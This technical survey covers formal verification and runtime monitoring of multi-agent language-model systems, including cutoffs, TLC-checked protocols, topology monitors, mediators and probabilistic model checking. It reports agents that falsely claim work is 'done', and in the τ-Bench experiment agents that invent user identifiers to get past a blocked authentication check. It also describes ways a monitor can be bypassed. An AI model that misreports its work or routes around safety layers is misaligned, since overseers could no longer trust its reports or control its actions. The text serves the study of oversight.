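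*Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) explains that every system has a cutoff for any given safety property, but that the cutoff can be far too large to use. The paper also constructs a small agent program in which an error state is reachable only with 16 or more agents, so a check with 15 would miss it.

Besides cutoffs, *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) lists two common ways to achieve decidability. One is to replace the unlimited system with a finite abstraction. The other applies to well-structured systems, in which, roughly, adding agents never prevents a step that was possible before. A rule such as "L may finish if no worker is busy" violates this condition, because adding a busy worker can prevent L from finishing.

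Removing the limit on the number of agents can even make the problem easier. According to *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020), checking liveness for a certain kind of shared-memory system is PSPACE-complete when the number of processes is fixed, but in NP, which researchers believe is easier, when the number is unlimited. Such results often require all agents to be identical. A supervision chain also has a leader with its own set of states, so a result for leaderless systems doesn't automatically apply to L and its workers.

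Without a cutoff, checking teams of up to N workers doesn't establish that larger teams are correct. Suppose L's queue holds three reports and drops the fourth. If three workers each report once, every report arrives, but with a fourth worker L may lose a report and wait forever. A bounded search such as TraceFix's can find this fault by reporting any run that overfills a queue, but only if the model contains a fourth worker.

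The simplest solution is to limit the deployed system to the team size that was checked. If the program that creates workers blocks a fourth, a check with up to three covers every team that can occur. As with a lease, ordinary code has to enforce the limit. Depth needs its own limit or a proof by contracts, since a cutoff for the number of workers under one lead doesn't cover workers that create their own workers.

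Even with a fixed number of agents, the plan may not exist until the job is under way. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentProof, a tool that checks workflow graphs, can handle up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but it needs the whole graph in advance. A program could check L's plan first if L writes all of it before delegating anything, but there is no complete graph to check if L chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Dantas and colleagues found no study that offered guarantees over full plans and could also handle open-ended plans of this kind.

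## From the verified model to running language-model agents

A proof about L covers a transition system with a fixed list of steps. The deployed L is a language model that reads a prompt, and despite the proof it may skip a step, report work that nobody did, or ignore its instructions. TraceFix repairs a protocol until the model checker finds no fault, then copies each agent's verified program word for word into that agent's prompt, where the agent only reads it.

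### A model call as a free choice

In the verified program, a call to the language model appears as a free choice among the allowed outputs. For W1, it could look like this:

```
either  send "done" to L
or      send "failed" to L
or      send "blocked" to L
```

TLC checks all three branches, even one that, as Xia and colleagues point out, a particular language model would almost never take. A property that passes therefore holds however badly W1 chooses among the three, but W1 can also do things that aren't on the list:

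| What the deployed W1 does | Does the free choice cover it? |
|---|---|
| Reports blocked when it could have continued | Yes |
| Reports done without running the query | It covers the message, but not the fact that it is false |
| Writes "nearly finished" | No |
| Locks the template before the database | No, if the program has the opposite order |
| Stops responding | No, unless there is a branch for "no answer" |

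Ordinary code can close some of these gaps. If the software accepts only the three words, W1 can't send a fourth, and a time-out can turn silence into "no answer". A false "done" is harder to prevent, because someone has to check the work itself.

The free choice also doesn't record how often W1 takes each branch, so a branch it takes once in a million jobs counts as much as one it takes every day.

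### Four ways to run the same protocols

Xia and colleagues tested how much the software around the agents matters. They ran their 48 tasks under four architectures, with two language models, three levels of injected faults (none, one or two) and three repetitions, which makes 3,456 runs. The architectures differ in how much the software controls:

- **Chat-only:** the agents talk in a shared chat room and have no locks, channels or protocol.
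- **Prompt-only:** the agents have the protocol in their prompts and tools for locks and messages, but the software checks only that the requested tool exists.
- **Topology-monitored:** the prompts and tools are the same, but a monitor rejects any message or lock request that isn't on the agent's list of permitted operations.
- **Mediator-enforced:** a mediator handles all locks and messages for the agents, so they can't break the coordination rules.

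These are the results for gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs per architecture:

| Architecture | Runs that met all objectives | Average share of objectives met | Runs in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology-monitored | 81.5% | 89.4% | 8.8% |
| Prompt-only | 69.7% | 86.2% | 21.1% |
| Mediator-enforced | 44.7% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Chat-only | 29.3% | 75.0% | 32.6% |

The prompt-only and topology-monitored runs differ only in the monitor, so comparing them shows its effect. The monitor rejected 1,354 operations, about three per run, and the rate of deadlock or livelock fell by more than half. Chat-only is a weak baseline because its agents could not reserve a shared resource, and 61.2 percent of their tool calls ran into a resource another agent was using.

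The mediator had the fewest deadlocks and livelocks but met all objectives in fewer than half of its runs. At least half of its runs ended without a deadlock or livelock but with objectives unmet. According to Xia and colleagues, the mediator had no way to adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly. If W1's database query fails in a way the protocol doesn't cover, for example, the objective stays unfinished under the mediator, whereas under the monitor W1 can try a different query or ask L for help over a permitted channel.

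Enforcement helped more when the language model was weaker. With gpt-5-nano, the average share of objectives met fell by about 15 points under the monitor and the mediator, and by 30 to 36 points under the other two architectures. This difference more likely comes from the software that enforced part of the verified protocol than from the protocol itself. Xia and colleagues credit the protocol, but the prompt-only agents also had it in their prompts.

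Both models are small and date from 2025, and Xia and colleagues wrote the tasks, so the rates may not carry over to current agents. The rates also combine deadlock and livelock. TLC had ruled out only deadlock, so the 4.5 percent rate with the mediator doesn't by itself contradict the verification.

### When blocking isn't enough

Other work has found the same conflict between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment on τ-Bench, a benchmark in which agents carry out transactions for users under written policies. A safety layer blocked up to 94 percent of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the layer blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an authentication check. The experiment used two fairly small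 open-weight models, and nobody has replicated it.

Blocking interferes less with the task if the software also offers an alternative. Agent-C, another system in the survey, restricts the language model while it writes a tool call, so that the finished call follows the rules. This raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7 to 100 percent and its task score from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. In a supervision chain, software that refuses a payment should therefore offer a permitted next step, such as asking H for approval.

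### Deadlocks that the monitor allows

Xia and colleagues also tested whether verification itself helps. For 15 tasks, they ran a protocol that had passed TLC and a version that had failed, both under the topology monitor, for a total of 135 runs of each version. Deadlock or livelock occurred in 42 runs (31.1 percent) with the failed protocols and 19 runs (14.1 percent) with the verified ones. The average share of objectives met was 72.6 percent with the failed protocols and 82.1 percent with the verified ones. The difference was largest when tools failed, because failures lead to retries, which the unverified protocols often handled badly.

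One of the tasks shows why ordinary testing isn't a good substitute for model checking. In its failed protocol, a developer held the code repository while waiting for the build server, and another agent did the reverse. TLC found this circular wait, but none of the nine runs with that protocol ended in deadlock. With injected faults, agents using the failed protocol met only 70.8 to 79.2 percent of the objectives, compared with 100 percent for the repaired version.

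Deadlocks remained with verified protocols because the monitor ignores the order of steps. Suppose the verified protocol tells W1 and W2 to lock the accounts database before the report template, but W2's language model does it the other way round:

| Step | Request | On the agent's list? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W1 locks the database | Yes | W1 gets it |
| 2 | W2 locks the template | Yes | W2 gets it |
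| 3 | W1 locks the template | Yes | W1 waits for W2 |
| 4 | W2 locks the database | Yes | W2 waits for W1 |

The monitor permits every request, but the agents still deadlock. Xia and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a program counter for each agent, which records where the agent is in its verified program. The monitor would then reject step 2, because W2's program doesn't allow the template yet.

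A counter can stop W2 from taking the wrong step but can't make it take the right one, so the chain still needs time-outs. The counter could also make the monitor as rigid as the mediator unless the verified program has branches for failed tools.

### What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

A model checker examines every run of a model, while a runtime monitor sees part of one real run. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, describes a monitoring system for language-model agents and allows for three answers about a requirement: true, false and inconclusive. A monitor should answer "true" or "false" only if no continuation of the run could change the answer:

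| Requirement | What the monitor can conclude |
|---|---|
| L never finishes while a worker is busy | False as soon as it happens, inconclusive until then |
| H is eventually informed | True as soon as H is informed, inconclusive until then |
| Every do(t) eventually gets an answer | Always inconclusive |
| Every do(t) gets an answer within 65 seconds | False once a command has waited longer, inconclusive until then |

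The third requirement is a liveness property, so no finite run can refute it. No finite run can confirm it either, because O could always send another command that gets no answer. But if the chain shuts down, any open command counts as unanswered. In a chain that runs indefinitely, the monitor needs a deadline for answers.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitoring algorithm that pauses, rolls back or escalates when a property is violated, and adds 1 to a "watchdog" counter when the result is inconclusive. This counter suits open commands but not safety rules. A safety rule that everyone has followed also gives an inconclusive result, so its counter would rise even when nothing is wrong.

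A monitor also needs a record of the relevant past events. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that many guardrails for agents check each tool call in isolation. Such guardrails can block payments above $10,000, but not payments that H hasn't approved, because the approval is an earlier event.

A monitor with memory still fails if its records leave out too much. If the record contains only "approved" and "payment requested", a request to pay invoice 18 looks legitimate after H has approved invoice 17. Ferrando proves that a monitor can give exact answers if and only if runs that produce the same record always need the same answer. This is a counterpart to the observability condition for controllers. A monitor that blocks every ambiguous payment is safe but also blocks legitimate ones.

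The approval should also reach the monitor from the software that H uses, and not from a message that L wrote.

### When a monitor prevents harm

To prevent a bad payment, a monitor has to stop it before it goes through. Ferrando proves that a monitor keeps all completed actions within a safety rule under four conditions:

1. Every action passes through a point where the software can hold it back.
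2. The software handles one action at a time, so no other action slips in between the check and the release.
3. The monitor rejects every action that would break the rule.
4. A rejected action doesn't go through, and neither does any action if the monitor fails.

The proof is by induction. At the start, nobody has done anything, so the rule holds. A rejected action changes nothing, and a released one has passed the check, so the rule still holds after each step.

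Each condition can fail in an ordinary deployment. W1 may be able to reach the payment service without going through the monitor, or the developer may have configured the system to allow payments when the monitor doesn't respond in time. Two workers might also simultaneously request payments that are each within the budget but together exceed it.

A blocked request can also cause a monitor to reject later requests that have been approved. Suppose the rule is "no agent ever requests an unapproved payment". If L makes one such request, the rule is broken for good, even though the monitor blocked the payment. A monitor that rejects everything once a rule is broken would then also reject invoice 18, which H has approved. Resetting the monitor could erase its record that H has withdrawn another approval. Ferrando instead has the monitor check each new request against the actions that went through,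 while a separate log keeps the blocked attempt.

If L belongs to another company, O's monitor can hold back O's own commands but not the actions of L or its workers, so O depends on the other company's monitor.

### The probability that an alarm arrives

Neither the free choice nor the monitor shows how often a failure is likely to happen. Probabilistic model checking adds probabilities to the steps of a transition system and computes the chance that a property holds.

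Suppose W1 sends an alarm that must pass through L and O to H, and each of the three links delivers it with probability 0.95. If the links fail independently, the alarm arrives with probability

$$0.95^3 \approx 0.857$$

so about one alarm in seven gets lost. Now let each sender try a second time if the first attempt fails. If the second attempt is independent of the first, a link fails only when both do, and the probability becomes

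$$(1 - 0.05^2)^3 = 0.9975^3 \approx 0.993$$

Only about one alarm in 130 gets lost. But the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. If L's language model mistakes the alarm for a progress report and tells O "working", it may well do the same again. Suppose four out of five failures on each link have a cause that also defeats the second attempt:

| Assumption about failures | One attempt per link | Two attempts per link |
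|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 0.857 | 0.993 |
| Four out of five repeat on the second attempt | 0.857 | 0.884 |
| All repeat on the second attempt | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Unknown (guaranteed minimum) | 0.850 | 0.850 |

The last row gives the worst case when the designer knows only that each attempt succeeds 95 percent of the time. The three links could then fail on different occasions, which would lose 3 × 5 = 15 percent of the alarms. The second attempt could also fail whenever the first does, so retries don't improve the guarantee.

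Adding a second route for the alarm is often better than retrying the first. If W1's software also sends the alarm directly to H, and this route works 95 percent of the time and shares no causes of failure with the chain, the alarm arrives with probability 1 − 0.143 × 0.05, or about 0.993. The direct route should use ordinary code and a separate network connection, since a second message through the same language model would be subject to the same mistakes.

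*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) uses worst cases of this kind in a monitor. Suppose an agent wants to send a text based on two messages, and a classifier gives a 45 percent chance that the first is confidential and a 25 percent chance that the second is. A monitor that blocks only messages more than 50 percent likely to be confidential would let both through. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59 percent if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70 percent otherwise. The proposed monitor uses the highest possible value and blocks the text.

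Calculating the exact worst case takes exponentially more work as the run gets longer, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster method. This method never underestimates the risk, but it may overestimate the risk and block a harmless action. It also assumes that attackers can't change the error rates, which is doubtful if they can choose what the classifier reads.

The figure of 0.95 also needs evidence. If a link loses 5 of 100 test messages, the best estimate of its loss rate is 5 percent, but the paper's method gives an upper limit of about 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. If three links each delivered 90 percent of messages, only 72.9 percent of the alarms would arrive.

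### Choices and chances in the same model

A Markov decision process is a transition system in which some steps are free choices and others have probabilities. Suppose L has received W1's alarm about a failed login and can do one of three things:

| L's choice | Chance that W1 recovers or H learns of the problem |
|---|---|
| Forward the alarm | 0.95² ≈ 0.903 |
| Have W1 try again first, which works 20% of the time, and otherwise forward it | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.903 ≈ 0.922 |
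| Report "working" | 0 |

A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm computes the highest and lowest probability over all choices, which are 0.922 and 0 here. The lowest value is the guarantee. If ordinary code prevents L from reporting "working" after an alarm, the guarantee rises from 0 to 0.903, no matter how L's language model chooses between the other two options.

*Model Checking Probabilistic Multiparty Session Types* (Junge, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives such models from programs, using session types bottom-up, without a global description of the exchange. The types represent decisions that depend on data as nondeterministic choices, and keep the probabilities of random decisions where these are known. The result is a finite Markov decision process, even when the program's data could take infinitely many values.

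In their example, a worker moves a counter up or down and switches direction depending on its value. A switch to "down" causes a deadlock with probability 0.1. A switch back to "up" ends the session successfully with probability 0.2. The counter can grow without limit, but the type ignores its value and lets the worker switch at any time. In the worst case, the worker keeps switching until the session ends or deadlocks. If s is the chance of avoiding deadlock, then

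$$s = 0.9 \times (0.2 + 0.8\,s)$$

because the worker has to survive the switch to "down", and the switch back then either ends the session or starts another round. This gives s = 9/14, or about 0.64. Junge and colleagues prove that the real program avoids deadlock with at least this probability, under a fairness assumption. They also prove lower bounds for liveness, and their tool translates the types into PRISM's language.

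The method assumes that the probabilities in the program are correct. A programmer knows the odds of a simulated coin toss, but nobody knows in advance how often L's language model will misread an alarm.

### Learning the probabilities from past runs

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning the probabilities while the agent works. A developer defines the states, such as "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and the software records each move between them. It builds a Markov decision process from the observed frequencies, updates it continuously, and checks it at intervals with Storm. If the expected number of remaining steps gets very high, the agent is probably in a loop, and the software can stop it. This would be a way to detect a livelock in a supervision chain before the deadline.

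Koohestani uses RepairAgent, a program that fixes software bugs, as an example. After forming a hypothesis, RepairAgent might search the code in 75 percent of cases and look for similar function calls in the other 25 percent. The verification software could then compute the highest probability of a successful repair. That probability applies if the agent makes the best choice in every state, so it can be too high for an agent that chooses badly. To predict what the agent will do, the model has to include how often the agent makes each choice.

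AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and the paper doesn't measure how accurate the tool's predictions are. The paper covers only one agent and leaves multi-agent systems to future work.

*ProbGuard* (2025) describes a related system that learns its model from runs collected before deployment and doesn't update it afterwards. The model uses observed frequencies and has no free choices. When the estimated risk gets too high, the system adds a warning to the agent's prompt. Dantas and colleagues report that these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 percent in household tasks, and the agent still completed 80.4 percent of the tasks. In simulated driving, the system warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms.

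Learned models are least reliable for rare failures. If L passed on the alarm in all 100 recorded runs, the observed frequency of failure is zero, but the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. A designer can reduce this problem by deliberately causing failures in test runs, as Xia and colleagues did. The recorded frequencies can also become wrong when the language model, the prompt or the kind of task changes.

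### The scale of the evidence

Dantas and colleagues' survey found that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a realistic software job can take hundreds. Runtime monitors avoid this limit because they check one action at a time. AgentSpec, for example, needs only milliseconds per rule, but it was the only one of six enforcement systems whose overhead was reported in milliseconds.

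The evidence on multi-agent systems is more limited. Only two of the 38 studies verify such systems, and both reduce the system to a single automaton, so they don't examine agents acting at the same time. The survey found no evaluation of AgentSpec or ProbGuard with more than one agent.

The limit of 30 actions applies to plans, not protocols. TraceFix, which isn't among the 38 studies, could verify protocols with millions of states because it modelled only locks and messages, not the content of the work.

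Errors can also enter before any checking starts, when someone translates a requirement into a formula. On a benchmark for translating planning problems into a formal language, GPT-4o produced valid syntax in 96.1 percent of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8 percent. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2 percent. These models are older, and translating planning problems differs from writing formulas for a supervision chain, so current error rates may be much lower. But a model checker will accept a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning, so a person who knows the requirement should check the formula against a few example runs.

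The survey may have missed relevant work. One person selected the studies, and when the team repeated the search in September 2026, it found 11 suitable papers, including AgentGuard, that weren't among the 38. Ten of them had appeared before the original search.
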